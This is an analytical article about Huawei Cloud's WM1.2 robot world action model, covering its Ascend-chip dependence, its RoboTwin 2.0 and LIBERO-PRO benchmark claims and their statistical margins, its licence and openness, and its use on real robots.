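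WM1.2 combines a robot policy and video prediction in one network, which may be new on Ascend. Huanqiu reported in September 2025 that Huawei's Ascend cloud could already train and run several robot policies, including OpenVLA and OpenPI, and the examples above covered video prediction. Huawei Cloud also reports that it pre-trained WM1.2 on Ascend. That would be a real advance over the earlier ports, though a smaller one than the article describes.

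### Can it run on other chips?

Nothing about the checkpoints ties them to Ascend. They store weights in BF16, a number format that Nvidia's recent processors also use. Ultralytics, which develops image-recognition models, describes a CANN tool that compiles a network into a form only Ascend can run, but a BF16 checkpoint has not gone through that step.

Software is the obstacle to running the model on Nvidia hardware. The Docker image contains libraries for Ascend and ARM64, so it would be of little use on a typical Nvidia workstation with an x86 processor. An engineer would have to install ordinary PyTorch, replace any calls to torch_npu or CANN, and find equivalents for Ascend-specific routines. This would reverse the process of porting Cosmos to Ascend. A sensible check would be to give both versions the same images and starting noise and compare the resulting movements.

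Porting the model to non-Ascend chips should be feasible if the published code is mostly standard PyTorch, but slow if it contains many custom routines. Neither the launch reports nor Le Fil Robotique's summary mentions support for other chips, so for now developers should plan on using Ascend.

Developers may well want to port WM1.2 to Nvidia hardware, because many robots carry an Nvidia computer. Zhidongxi's *上海AI独角兽，开源具身端侧推理引擎，延迟降至26ms* (2026) reports on APXInf, software from Infinigence AI and two universities for running models on the robot itself. The article names three platforms, the RTX 4090, Jetson Orin and Jetson Thor, all from Nvidia. On Jetson Thor, APXInf cut the delay of π0.5 from 278 milliseconds to under 26. A company with an Nvidia-based robot could send its camera images to an Ascend server instead of porting WM1.2, but the robot would then depend on the network connection.

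### Is a second hardware base worth the trouble?

The most practical argument for a model built for Ascend is supply. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly, so a Chinese robot company can't be sure which Nvidia processors it will be able to buy in two years. Buyers have already been shifting away from Nvidia. CFi.CN's *国产大模型加速适配昇腾算力 物理AI闭环训练提速* (2026), a short digest for investors, cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia's share of AI accelerators in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Ascend's rose to 28%.

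TMTPost's contributor also argues that Nvidia's tools make developers dependent on the company. Nvidia supplies robot models, simulators and onboard computers along with its chips, and the article mentions the release of its GR00T 2 robot model on 9 November. As developers adapt their data formats and training code to these products, switching to another supplier becomes more expensive. Any change in Nvidia's policy or management then affects everyone who builds on its products.

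This is a good argument for being able to switch suppliers, but it applies to Huawei too. The release's Docker image is for ModelArts, Huawei Cloud's AI development service, and a company that builds everything on ModelArts and CANN has replaced one supplier with another. It becomes independent only if it can run its models on both suppliers' systems, and then it has to pay for two sets of software and tests.

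Using Ascend has drawbacks. RLinf's version 0.3 instructions still labelled installation on Ascend "experimental", despite the project's work with Huawei Cloud. New robot models usually appear first with code for CUDA, so Ascend users have to wait for a port or write one, and the port may be incomplete, as with Cosmos-Predict2.5. Ascend also has fewer developers, so users who run into an error are less likely to find a published fix.

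WM1.2 is useful to a Chinese company that can't get enough Nvidia processors, even if the model is only as good as its rivals, because Huawei Cloud has already adapted it to Ascend. A company with a working Nvidia system has much less reason to switch. Huawei Cloud could strengthen its case by publishing the time and cost of post-training WM1.2 to the same success rate, with the same data, on 910Cs and on a comparable Nvidia cluster.

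## The two benchmark results

Huawei Cloud relies mainly on two simulated tests as evidence that Ascend can train a leading robot model. WM1.2 averaged 88.98% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 81.7% on what the Chinese press calls "LiberoPro 2.0", and the company says the model came first on both. According to TMTPost's contributor, Huawei Cloud takes these results to mean that Chinese processors can produce a world-leading model of this kind.

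ifeng Tech reported both averages, which are Huawei Cloud's own figures. Neither that report nor the accounts in Zhidongxi and TMTPost give results for individual tasks or explain how the company trained the model for the tests, although the training matters a great deal.

### RoboTwin 2.0

RoboTwin 2.0 tests two-armed robots. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 tasks, such as handing a block from one arm to the other, opening a laptop and hanging up a mug. The tasks run in SAPIEN, a physics simulator, according to Hugging Face's guide to the benchmark, *RoboTwin 2.0*.

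The same software produces training data. A language model writes a program for each task, the simulator runs the program ten times, and a second model checks the runs for the step that failed. The first model then corrects the program, for up to five rounds. Programs that work can generate any number of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues released more than 100,000 demonstrations for five types of robot.

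The scenes can be clean, with a tidy table under fixed lighting, or randomised, where the simulator adds clutter and changes the lighting, background and table height. The clutter comes from a library of 731 objects, and the software leaves out any that look too much like the object the robot needs.

Chen and colleagues used the Aloha-AgileX robot for their benchmark. They trained a separate policy for each task on 50 clean demonstrations, then tested it 100 times in clean scenes and 100 times in randomised ones. The score is the success rate, averaged over the 50 tasks. The randomised tests measured how well a policy performs in conditions missing from those demonstrations.

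The policies did much worse in randomised scenes than in clean ones. The success rate of π0, a VLA, fell from 46.4% to 16.3%. DP3, a policy that works from 3D points, did best in clean scenes with 55.2% but fell to 5.0% in randomised ones. Chen and colleagues attribute part of DP3's strong clean result to the simulator's perfect point clouds. WM1.2 also takes depth and point clouds as input. If Huawei Cloud gave it the simulator's versions during the test, it had cleaner data than a real depth sensor provides, and an advantage over rivals that use only colour video.

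Many recent models train on far more data than the original benchmark allowed. *LD4WAM*, a paper on another WAM, lists 50 clean and 500 randomised demonstrations per task. Fast-WAM's training set had the same mix, so the model had already trained on scenes like those in the randomised test.

The difference can be large. π0 scored 16.3% in randomised scenes in the original paper, but Wizwand's *Bimanual Robotic Manipulation on RoboTwin Hard 2.0*, a page that collects published scores, lists it at 58.4%. Wizwand doesn't give the training data, so the cause of the 42-point gap is uncertain, but the most likely explanation is training on randomised demonstrations.

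Randomised data from other tasks helps much less. Chen and colleagues trained π0 on 9,600 randomised demonstrations from 32 tasks, and then on 50 clean demonstrations of each new task. Its success rate on the new tasks in randomised scenes rose from 22.5% to 29.1%. A score near 90% therefore probably depends on training on the same tasks in similar scenes.

### LIBERO-PRO and the unexplained "2.0"

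The second benchmark is a response to a problem with LIBERO, the set of single-arm tasks on which most recent models score above 90%. LIBERO tests a model on the tasks it trained on, and the objects start in almost the same places. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that a model can do well by memorising movements. (They are a different group from Zhou, Ni and colleagues, who built Simple-WAM.)

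In one task, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper at the usual spot. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

The random-letter test is the weakest of these, because doing the usual task is a fairly reasonable response to a meaningless instruction. It is harder to explain the empty grasp as reasonable, or the failure in another test, where models could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when the instruction asked for both.

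LIBERO-PRO turns such checks into a benchmark by changing LIBERO's tasks in five ways. Most of the examples here come from *hf libero pro*, the documentation of a software package for running it:

- **Object:** the cup has a different colour, texture or size.
- **Position:** the cup and the bowl stand in different places.
- **Wording:** "Grasp the mug" becomes "Pick up the cup".
- **Task:** "Pick up the mug" becomes "Pick up the butter".
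- **Environment:** the main table becomes a kitchen table.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. All three had scored above 90% on the original LIBERO but did far worse when object positions or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

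*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that π0 averages 36.0% over five kinds of change, and 40.5% with the paper's method added. The collapse to 0.0% described in the abstract applies only to the worst cases.

An average can hide memorisation, because some of the changes, such as new wording, hardly affect a model that ignores its visual input and instructions. A model that simply replays its training movements might succeed 95% of the time when the object's colour, the wording or the background changes, and never when the position or the task changes. Its average over the five types of change would be 57%.

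WM1.2's 81.7% is too high for that. Even with perfect scores for object, wording and environment, it would need to average about 54% on position and task to reach 81.7% overall. Some papers, such as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), leave out the environment changes, which raises the minimum to 63%. If Huawei Cloud used the standard changes and weighted them equally, its model handled some of the position and task changes, which the 2025 models mostly could not.

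That conclusion also depends on the changed scenes being new to the model, because otherwise the test can't expose memorisation. The package lets users set and combine the changes through a configuration file, so a developer could create similar scenes, collect demonstrations in them and train on those. A model trained this way might score 81.7% while still relying largely on practised movements. π0 scored 36.0% without additional training for the test, so the two scores may measure different things.

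The version number is also unexplained. Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe a single benchmark called LIBERO-PRO and no version 2.0. The label probably comes from Huawei Cloud rather than from a journalist's confusion with RoboTwin 2.0, because Le Fil Robotique's summary of the release documentation also has "LIBERO-Pro 2.0". It may refer to a later revision of the benchmark or to the company's own selection of changes. If the second version is easier or harder than the first, the 81.7% score can't be compared with older scores.

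### Is WM1.2 first?

On RoboTwin 2.0, at least three models have higher published scores:

| Model | Clean | Randomised | Average | Training demonstrations per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProWAM | 93.9% | 92.8% | 93.4% | Probably as Fast-WAM | *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) |
| Fast-WAM | – | – | 91.8% | 50 clean, 500 randomised | Yuan and colleagues |
| LingBot-VA | – | 91.55% | – | – | Wizwand |
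| **WM1.2** | – | – | **88.98%** | Undisclosed | ifeng Tech |
| Motus | – | 87.0% | – | – | Wizwand |
| π0.5 | – | 76.8% | – | – | Wizwand |
| InstinctWAM, 16 tasks | 61.6% | 58.4% | 60.0% | About 580 | *InstinctWAM (RoboTwin 2.0)* |
| π0, original protocol | 46.4% | 16.3% | 31.4% | 50 clean | Chen and colleagues |

ProWAM is a WAM that adjusts how much it relies on its forecast as a task progresses. *Learning to Use Imagination* cites Fast-WAM as one source of its test protocol, which is the basis for the table's assumption of similar training. LingBot-VA is the predecessor of Robbyant's LingBot-VA 2.0. Two other rivals can't be compared on RoboTwin because neither GigaAI's model card for GigaWorld-Policy-0.5 nor Dexmal's *DW05-Robotwin* gives a success rate.

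WM1.2 therefore doesn't have the highest published score on RoboTwin 2.0. Its rivals' results were already out when it launched. Wizwand dates the LingBot-VA result to January 2026, and the ProWAM paper appeared in September. TMTPost's contributor writes that the world's best models have taken turns at the top of both benchmarks, so the claim may describe one moment, but only on a list that omitted these models.

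Such a list could exist, because leaderboards often contain only the models that developers submit. Wizwand's page, for instance, has five entries and omits both ProWAM and Fast-WAM. WM1.2 would come second there, behind LingBot-VA. RoboTwin also has an official leaderboard, which Hugging Face's guide links to. The launch reports don't specify a leaderboard or a date, so readers can't check which list Huawei Cloud meant.

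The claim could also be true under the original training rules. If WM1.2 reached 88.98% after only 50 clean demonstrations per task, its success rate would be almost three times π0's under those rules, and the higher scores of models trained on 550 demonstrations would not contradict the claim. This would be a much more important result than a narrow lead on a leaderboard. But Huawei Cloud would then have every reason to mention the 50 demonstrations, and the launch reports don't mention them, so it more likely used a larger training set.

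A third possibility is a comparison within a smaller group, such as models trained on Chinese processors. WM1.2 may well lead that group, but the group probably has few members.

For LIBERO-PRO, the claim is more plausible but no better documented. The averages for π0, 36.0% and 40.5%, are less than half of WM1.2's. But one result suggests the lead may depend on which kinds of systems are counted. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a method that controls a robot through programs and improves the programs by editing them. On ten LIBERO tasks with changed positions, its success rates range from about 97% to 100%. The setting appears to match LIBERO-PRO's position test, which π0 and OpenVLA failed. The result covers only one kind of change on one group of tasks, so it doesn't refute Huawei Cloud's claim, but it shows that a system can now pass the position test.

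### How precise are the averages?

Two decimal places suggest more precision than a test of this size can provide. For a success rate *p* over *n* attempts, the 95% margin of error from chance is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Huawei Cloud's number of attempts is unknown, so the margins for WM1.2 in this table rest on the protocols that other researchers used:

| Result | Attempts | Margin in percentage points |
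|---|---|---|
| WM1.2 on RoboTwin, 88.98% | 5,000 (50 tasks × 100) | ±0.9 |
| The same, with clean and randomised scenes | 10,000 | ±0.6 |
| WM1.2 on LIBERO-PRO, 81.7% | 3,200 (16 combinations × 200) | ±1.3 |
| The same, with five changes and 50 attempts per task | 10,000 | ±0.8 |
| InstinctWAM in clean scenes, 61.6% | 320 (16 tasks × 20) | ±5.3 |

The 3,200 attempts come from *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, which tests four groups of ten tasks, with 20 attempts at each task under each of four kinds of change.

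The formula slightly overstates the error when a benchmark always uses the same tasks. If WM1.2 always succeeded on 40 tasks and succeeded 44.9% of the time on the other ten, it would also average 88.98%, but only those ten would add any error. The margin for 5,000 attempts would then be 0.6 points instead of 0.9.

Fast-WAM leads WM1.2 by 2.8 points. With 5,000 attempts per model, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.2 points, counting the error in both scores, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

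Luck in training might explain Fast-WAM's lead over WM1.2. A random seed determines a network's starting values and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce somewhat different policies. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* reports a standard deviation of 1.5 points for π0 on LIBERO over three training runs. With 20 attempts on each of 40 tasks, luck in the attempts accounts for about 1.1 points of that, which leaves roughly 1 point for the training itself. (Standard deviations combine as squares, so 1.1² + 1.0² ≈ 1.5².) Three runs give only a rough estimate, and these used a different model and benchmark. But if the same 1 point applied to WM1.2 and Fast-WAM, the margin of error for their difference would grow from 1.2 to about 3 points. Fast-WAM's lead would then be inconclusive, while ProWAM's lead of 4.4 points would still hold.

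Individual tasks can vary much more. In *SCOPE*, the comparison method opened a drawer in 78.67% of attempts, plus or minus 13.61 percentage points between runs.

Developers can also raise a score without improving the model, by choosing which version to report. If Huawei Cloud saved ten equally good checkpoints, tested each with 5,000 attempts and published the best result, the score would on average be about 0.7 points too high. This is because the highest of ten random draws lies on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, and one standard error here is 0.44 points. Choosing the number of noise-removal steps, the length of the action chunk or the running mode by test score inflates the result in the same way. Nothing suggests that Huawei Cloud did this more than its rivals, who can also run the public benchmark as often as they like.

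Each task makes up 2% of the RoboTwin average, so a model that always fails one task loses two points. The whole gap between WM1.2 and Fast-WAM could therefore come from two tasks. Fast-WAM's joint version almost always failed to open the microwave, for example. Success rates for each task would show whether WM1.2 is slightly worse at everything or fails badly at one or two tasks. The second case might not matter to a buyer whose robots don't need to do those tasks.

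### Repeating the tests

Outsiders should be able to check the scores, since the release supports evaluation on both benchmarks, according to Le Fil Robotique's summary. TMTPost's contributor writes that Huawei Cloud is opening the model that ranked first. Neither account links a particular checkpoint or running mode to a score.

Dexmal released a general DW05 checkpoint and a separate one for RoboTwin. Huawei Cloud's three checkpoints could follow a similar pattern, with one general model and one for each benchmark, but this is only a guess from the numbers.

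A university group with access to Ascend processors could do a rerun. If each attempt takes a minute, 5,000 attempts would take about 83 hours on one simulator, or a little over eight hours on ten. Testing all four running modes would take four times as long and would show how much lower the success rate is in the fastest mode. The group would need to publish the simulator version and random seeds with its results.

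Reproducing the published score would confirm that the model can do the tasks, but neither the score nor the weights would show how many demonstrations it was trained on. A better experiment would post-train the general checkpoint with the released code on 50 clean demonstrations per task, then test it in randomised scenes. This would put WM1.2 under the same limits as the policies in the original paper. For LIBERO-PRO, the equivalent is to train only on the original LIBERO demonstrations.

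No group outside Huawei appears to have published a rerun so far. This isn't surprising so soon after the release.

### Does success in simulation carry over to real robots?

Chen and colleagues ran tests on a real two-armed robot, but they were asking whether simulated *training data* helps. They trained a VLA called RDT on ten real demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking bowls and clicking a bell. Then they added 1,000 simulated demonstrations from randomised scenes. The success rates, averaged over the four tasks, were:

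| Real test scene | 10 real demonstrations | With 1,000 simulated ones added | Simulated ones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background, tidy | 29.5% | 43.0% | – |
| Familiar background, cluttered | 14.0% | 41.5% | – |
| New background, tidy | 15.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| New background, cluttered | 9.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

The simulated data helped most in difficult scenes. The 367% relative improvement cited in the paper's abstract is the rise from 9.0% to 42.0% in the last row. The average gain over all four rows is 24.4 percentage points, but even with the extra data, the robot failed more than half the time.

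These results make it plausible that skills learned in RoboTwin's scenes are useful on real robots. They can't show whether the model with the best simulated score is also the best on a real robot, because every test used the same model. LIBERO-PRO's tests were all in simulation. Neither study therefore provides a correlation between models' simulated and real success rates, which would be needed to predict WM1.2's real performance from its 88.98%.

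Experiments on other models suggest that simulation works fairly well for comparing two versions of the same model. Removing the video loss from Fast-WAM hurt its performance both in RoboTwin and at folding real towels, and Simple-WAM outperformed the version without future frames both in simulation and on a real robot.

It seems to work less well for models with different training. π0.5 scores far below Fast-WAM on RoboTwin, yet it beat Fast-WAM at folding towels. OpenWAM-α lost to π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus but came first on real robots, though the simulated test used one arm and the real one used two. Broad training with real robots may help on hardware in ways that a simulated test doesn't measure. These are only a few cases, and the towel comparison covers a single task, but they are a reason not to choose between WM1.2 and a rival based on a gap of a few points in simulation.

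Some newer benchmarks include both kinds of test. *WorldArena 2.0* describes one that combines simulated tests in RoboTwin and LIBERO with two tasks on a real AgileX robot, pouring water and wiping a table. Researchers will need to test many models to get a useful correlation from such data. If they tested five and found a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be zero or almost perfect.

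## What Huawei Cloud opened and what it kept

Anyone who wants to rerun WM1.2's benchmarks or put the model on a robot depends on the files Huawei Cloud released on 30 November. The fullest list of them comes from Le Fil Robotique. It is third-hand, so a visit to the repositories would be a better check:

- two repositories on GitCode
- three checkpoints in BF16
- code for post-training and inference
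- support for evaluation on RoboTwin 2.0 and "LIBERO-Pro 2.0"
- a Docker image for ModelArts, for Linux computers with ARM64 chips and Ascend processors

BF16 is a 16-bit number format with the range of an ordinary 32-bit number but only two or three significant digits. That is precise enough to run a model or to start post-training it. Resuming the original pre-training exactly where it stopped would also require the optimiser's running averages and usually a 32-bit copy of the weights, both of which companies rarely publish.

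The release is a public beta, so Huawei Cloud may still change the files. Teams that build on them should record which version they downloaded and keep a copy of its licence.

Most of what the company promised on 16 November seems to have arrived. The promises in this table come from Zhidongxi and TMTPost:

| Promised on 16 November | Reported after 30 November |
|---|---|
| Weights | Three checkpoints |
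| Inference code | Included |
| Post-training code | Included |
| Guide to pre-training or infrastructure practice | Not mentioned |

The guide may exist, since a summary of a few sentences could easily omit it. It matters because it could show how many processors the pre-training used and how Huawei Cloud prepared the data.

The company also made three broader commitments, according to ifeng Tech: to keep investing in robot models, to open its models, tools and technical practices, and to build industry products with partners. None has a deadline or a measurable target. The commitment to openness is also tied to Huawei's hardware, with Ascend cloud computing described as the base on which partners would develop and train.

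### Three tiers of access

TMTPost's contributor divides the offer into three tiers. The model files are the first, and anyone can download them.

The second tier is the CloudRobo platform, which outside developers can reach through programming interfaces, a command-line tool and plug-ins. They can connect their own models, data tools and training frameworks to it. "Open" has a different meaning here, because developers can use the platform but, as with Windows, cannot read or copy the software behind it.

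One of these interfaces is older than WM1.2. Huawei Cloud's *具身智能开发平台 CloudRobo SDK 参考* (2026), a manual dated 30 June, describes a software kit that connects a robot to models running in the cloud. The robot compresses its observations and sends them over an encrypted connection, and the cloud model sends back action commands. The robot and the server can verify each other's identity. Requests are asynchronous, so the robot's program can keep running while it waits for a reply.

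Huawei Cloud reserves the third tier, the training framework's engineering code and a library of Ascend code for world action models, for "core partners". Companies often share source code with chosen partners under contract, and everyone else still has no access to it. TMTPost's contributor nonetheless calls this the sharpest part of the strategy and writes that no competitor has done the same. The launch reports don't name the partners or explain how Huawei Cloud will choose them.

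Some of the knowledge is already public in CANN's code collection, which includes the AgiBot and Cosmos examples. The contributor of the AgiBot example left out the weights and data, and marked the example as not for commercial use. Partners probably also get the code for training across many processors and the routines Huawei Cloud tuned for WM1.2. A company with a few hundred recordings of its own robot can manage without either, but one that wants to pre-train a rival model on Ascend would have to redo much of the work.

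### The licence

The files are covered by the CloudRobo-WM License Agreement. Press accounts name the licence but don't describe its terms. A company's own licence can be almost as permissive as a standard one, or it can contain unexpected restrictions. Huawei's 2025 licence for its openPangu language models, for instance, forbids use in the European Union. WM1.2's licence may not have a similar clause, but developers have to read it to find out.

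Five parts of the licence would determine whether a company that post-trains WM1.2 for a shelf-stocking arm could sell 500 of those arms.

The first licence term to check is **commercial use**. If the licence covers only research, the company can test the arm but not sell it. A licence can also allow commercial use up to a certain size and require a separate agreement beyond that.

**Modification** covers the post-trained checkpoint. The company owns its recordings, but the new weights are derived from Huawei Cloud's, so the original terms would normally still apply to them. Some licences also forbid using a model's outputs to train a competing model.

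Whether a product involves **redistribution** depends on where the model runs. Installing it on each arm's computer gives 500 customers a copy of the weights. Running it on a server and sending the arms only movement commands usually doesn't count as distribution, so a license clause that prohibits the installed version may allow the hosted one.

**Restrictions on field or hardware** could rule out certain industries, countries or processors. If the licence limited the model to Ascend, users who comply with it could not run the model on other chips, even if porting were technically possible.

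The licence's **termination** terms are easy to overlook while a product is still a prototype. If Huawei Cloud could end the licence at will, a company with the model in 500 working robot arms might have to replace it in all of them.

DW05, Dexmal's robot model, is easier to assess because its licence is familiar. Dexmal distributes the RoboTwin version under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution on any hardware if users keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. The copyright permission is irrevocable as long as they follow the terms. Users lose the patent rights the licence grants them if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the work.

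Dexmal also lists the licences of the parts it built on. Alibaba's Wan2.2 and the text components are under Apache 2.0, and RoboTwin's code is under the similarly permissive MIT licence. A buyer would want the same list for WM1.2. If Huawei Cloud started from someone else's video model, that model's terms may still apply regardless of the new agreement.

Unitree calls UnifoLM-WMA-0 open-source on its project page but gives no licence there. It is usually described as licensed under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. If that is correct, a university can adapt the model and publish the result under the same terms with credit to Unitree, but the company with 500 arms would need a separate agreement.

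### Open weights, open-source software and open-source AI

Chinese and English reports alike call WM1.2 "open source". Three definitions are relevant, and the release does worse on each successive one.

**Open weights** means that anyone can download the trained model. The term has no single official definition, and companies use it for both lightly and heavily restricted models. WM1.2 qualifies if the three checkpoints are available as reported.

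The established definition of **open-source software** comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit. Programmers must have access to the source code in the form they would edit. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the program for any purpose, including commercial ones, and can't require a particular technology. WM1.2's inference and post-training code might qualify, depending on its licence. Either a ban on commercial use or a restriction to Ascend chips would disqualify it.

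**Open-source AI** is a newer OSI definition, which the organisation published in October 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, and three things that make this freedom practical:

- the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the processing of the data
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

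The data itself can stay private if its owner can't legally share it. Some free-software advocates consider the definition too weak for this reason.

DW05 makes a useful comparison, because Dexmal's code repository has files for training as well as inference:

| Requirement | WM1.2 | DW05 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Reportedly yes | Yes |
| Licence permits any use, changes and sharing | Unknown | Yes |
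| Code for running the model | Reportedly yes | Yes |
| Complete training code | No, partners only | Training code released, completeness unclear |
| Detailed information about the data | Not in the launch reports | No, only "multi-source dataset" |

WM1.2 fails the last definition even if its licence turns out to be as permissive as Apache 2.0, because the definition requires open training code and Huawei Cloud's third tier reserves that code for selected partners.

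DW05 comes closer but probably fails on data. Unitree gives more information about its data. It says that it adapted a video generator to robots using the Open-X collection, then trained the model, UnifoLM-WMA-0, on five of its own open datasets. But a ban on commercial use would rule it out under both OSI definitions. Even brief information about the data can be useful. For example, the page for the research checkpoint *pretrain_robot_only* names RoboCOIN as the source of its robot recordings. A researcher would still need to know which recordings were used, but can look at the collection to see which robots and tasks it contains.

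Like many companies in the industry, Huawei Cloud calls its model "open source" when only the weights and some of the code are public. The label is a poor guide for buyers because their needs differ. The company with 500 arms needs the right to sell them and may not care about the pre-training data. A laboratory that studies why robots fail needs that data more than it needs commercial rights.

### A laboratory with only Nvidia chips

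Suppose a university group has a robot arm and a few Nvidia processors but no Ascend hardware, and the licence allows research on any chip.

The group could start by inspecting the checkpoints and code, which requires an ordinary computer with enough memory but no robot. This could reveal several details missing from the launch reports, such as the model's size and the origin of its backbone.

Running the model is harder, because the university group would have to port the code and has no Ascend machine to produce reference results. Users of CANN's guide, *cosmos predict2.5*, who port in the other direction, can check their results against an Nvidia machine. If the group's arm misses the cup, the cause could be a porting error or the model itself.

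The group could solve this by renting an Ascend server for a few hours and saving reference outputs there. Without a server, the group could run RoboTwin and check whether the score is close to 88.98%. A score of 40% would point to a fault, but a score of 85% could mean a small error, a different running mode or a different checkpoint.

Post-training takes more memory than running the model. If WM1.2 had five billion weights, training all of them would need about 80 gigabytes at 16 bytes per weight, before counting the activations. The group could use **LoRA** instead, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 values and a thickness of 16, it has

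2 × 16 × 3,072 = 98,304

values to train, about 1% of the original 9.4 million. With similar savings in every layer, the total falls to about 11 gigabytes plus activations, which fits on a single good graphics card. The arm may learn a little less well than with full training.

The group couldn't repeat the pre-training even with more Nvidia chips, because it has neither the data nor the training framework. A laboratory with many Ascend processors would have the same problem unless Huawei Cloud accepted it as a partner.

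For most practical work, this group should probably begin with DW05. Dexmal's instructions are written for Nvidia's CUDA, and the RoboTwin download is complete, with the weights, normalisation statistics and the networks that encode images and text. WM1.2 would be worth the extra effort if the group wanted to study its design or found that it worked much better on the same arm.

### Are Chinese world models mostly closed?

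TMTPost's contributor writes that Chinese world models are generally not open-source, that most developers don't even release weights, and that no other Chinese world model is as open as WM1.2. The article cites "several third-party reports" as evidence that an open ecosystem is lacking, but doesn't name them.

Other counterexamples besides DW05 and UnifoLM-WMA-0 include Tencent Hunyuan's *HY-World-2.0* (2026), which generates 3D scenes from text or images. Tencent released it in stages between 16 April and 18 May 2026, with weights and inference code for several of its parts. The *Giga-World-1* page offers checkpoints and code for training, inference and data processing for a world model designed to evaluate robot policies. Xiaomi opened Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August, including post-training, deployment and benchmark code, according to TechNode, but that model is a VLA and so doesn't count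 as a world model here.

The claim that most Chinese world models are closed is plausible but unproven, and these four examples don't refute it. The same article puts the number of publicly known Chinese world models at 59, so at least 30 would have to be open for the claim to be false. Settling the question would require checking all 59, after deciding whether "open" means downloadable weights or something stricter.

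The claim about unmatched depth is weaker. Dexmal had already published training code for everyone when Huawei Cloud offered its own to selected partners. The contributor also complains that Chinese developers who open their models usually leave out the training data, but nothing in the reports on WM1.2 suggests that Huawei Cloud included any. Its release does go further in including a package for Ascend, since developers who use other open models often have to do that adaptation themselves.

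### Why give a model away?

The contributor's explanation for the closed models is more convincing. For a start-up whose main product is its model, publishing the weights gives away what investors paid for. A company that sells chips or computing time can use an open model to attract customers, because everyone who uses the model needs hardware to run it on. The article gives Nvidia and Meta as examples. Nvidia fits well, but Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertisements, not from computing and services as the article claims.

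A rough calculation shows why giving away the model and renting out processors can pay. If a customer runs 200 robots for 2,400 hours a year each, and each rented processor serves four robots, the fleet needs 120,000 processor-hours a year. At an invented price of 10 yuan an hour, that comes to 1.2 million yuan a year, before any post-training. A one-off fee for the model would have to be high to bring in as much, and would drive some customers away.

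Huawei Cloud's offer fits this pattern. The Docker image is for its paid ModelArts service. According to CFi.CN, a news site for investors, the company also gives approved projects up to 1 million yuan of computing support. A team that spends this credit on Ascend ends up with code, data and working habits that suit Ascend.

The larger sums come from custom work. According to ifeng Tech, the street-cleaning equipment maker Fulongma announced a three-year contract worth 200 million yuan in September. Huawei Cloud alone will develop and deploy the self-driving system for Fulongma's cleaning vehicles. The contract shows how a company can earn money from robots without charging for a model or building the machines, though it isn't a sale of WM1.2.

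Yicai Global's *Huawei Brings ‘Seres Model’ to Embodied AI With Yijiahe Partnership* compares another such deal, with the robot maker Yijiahe, to Huawei's work with the carmaker Seres. Seres builds the cars and manages the supply chain, while Huawei takes part in product definition, development, marketing and sales. In the Yijiahe deal, Huawei Cloud supplies the CloudRobo platform, computing and models. A free model helps start such partnerships because an engineer can try it before anyone negotiates a contract.

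Huawei Cloud says that 80% of Chinese embodied-AI companies have already chosen its Ascend cloud, The Paper reported. Zhidongxi suspects that the related claim of first place in the market rests on the company's own count of customers rather than an independent measure of revenue. Even if the 80% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much those companies use Ascend. A start-up that trains on Nvidia all year and rents Ascend for one trial would count as much as one that uses only Ascend. If many customers use Ascend only occasionally, a free model that already runs on it is a sensible way to get them to rent more.

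This motive doesn't explain the third tier, however. A chip seller should want everyone to have the Ascend training code, since each new user would need Ascend chips. Huawei Cloud may be withholding it because a rival cloud company with Ascend processors could use it to compete, which would help Huawei's chip sales but hurt its cloud business. The code may also be too unfinished to support for thousands of outside users, or more useful as a reward for companies that sign large contracts. Huawei Cloud hasn't given a reason. If the code is just unfinished, it may become public once it is ready, but it probably won't if the company is protecting its cloud business.

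## Use on working robots

A company that downloads WM1.2 still has to connect it to a robot. For this, Huawei Cloud offers its CloudRobo platform, which Huanqiu describes as three linked systems for producing data, training robots and managing them at work. The most detailed public guide to the process is Huawei Cloud's SDK manual of 30 June 2026, which predates WM1.2 and covers robot models in general.

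### From recordings to a connected arm

Suppose a developer wants an SO-ARM101, a small arm with an open-source design, to put a pen in a cup. The developer first calibrates the arm by moving each joint to the middle of its range and then to both limits, so the software can convert motor readings into joint positions. The developer then records demonstrations by moving a second arm by hand while the first arm copies it.

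To use the recordings, the developer must supply a configuration file that defines what each number means. The file links the robot's joint positions, its colour or depth images and the written instruction to the model's inputs, and links the model's outputs to the joints. In the manual's example, the model returns 100 steps at a time, each with seven values for six joints and a gripper.

CloudRobo checks the structure of this file, but a file that swaps the elbow and the wrist can still pass this check. The platform copies the file from the dataset to the model when training ends, and a deployed model keeps its copy even after a restart. If a developer later corrects only the dataset's copy, the arm will still make the same wrong movement.

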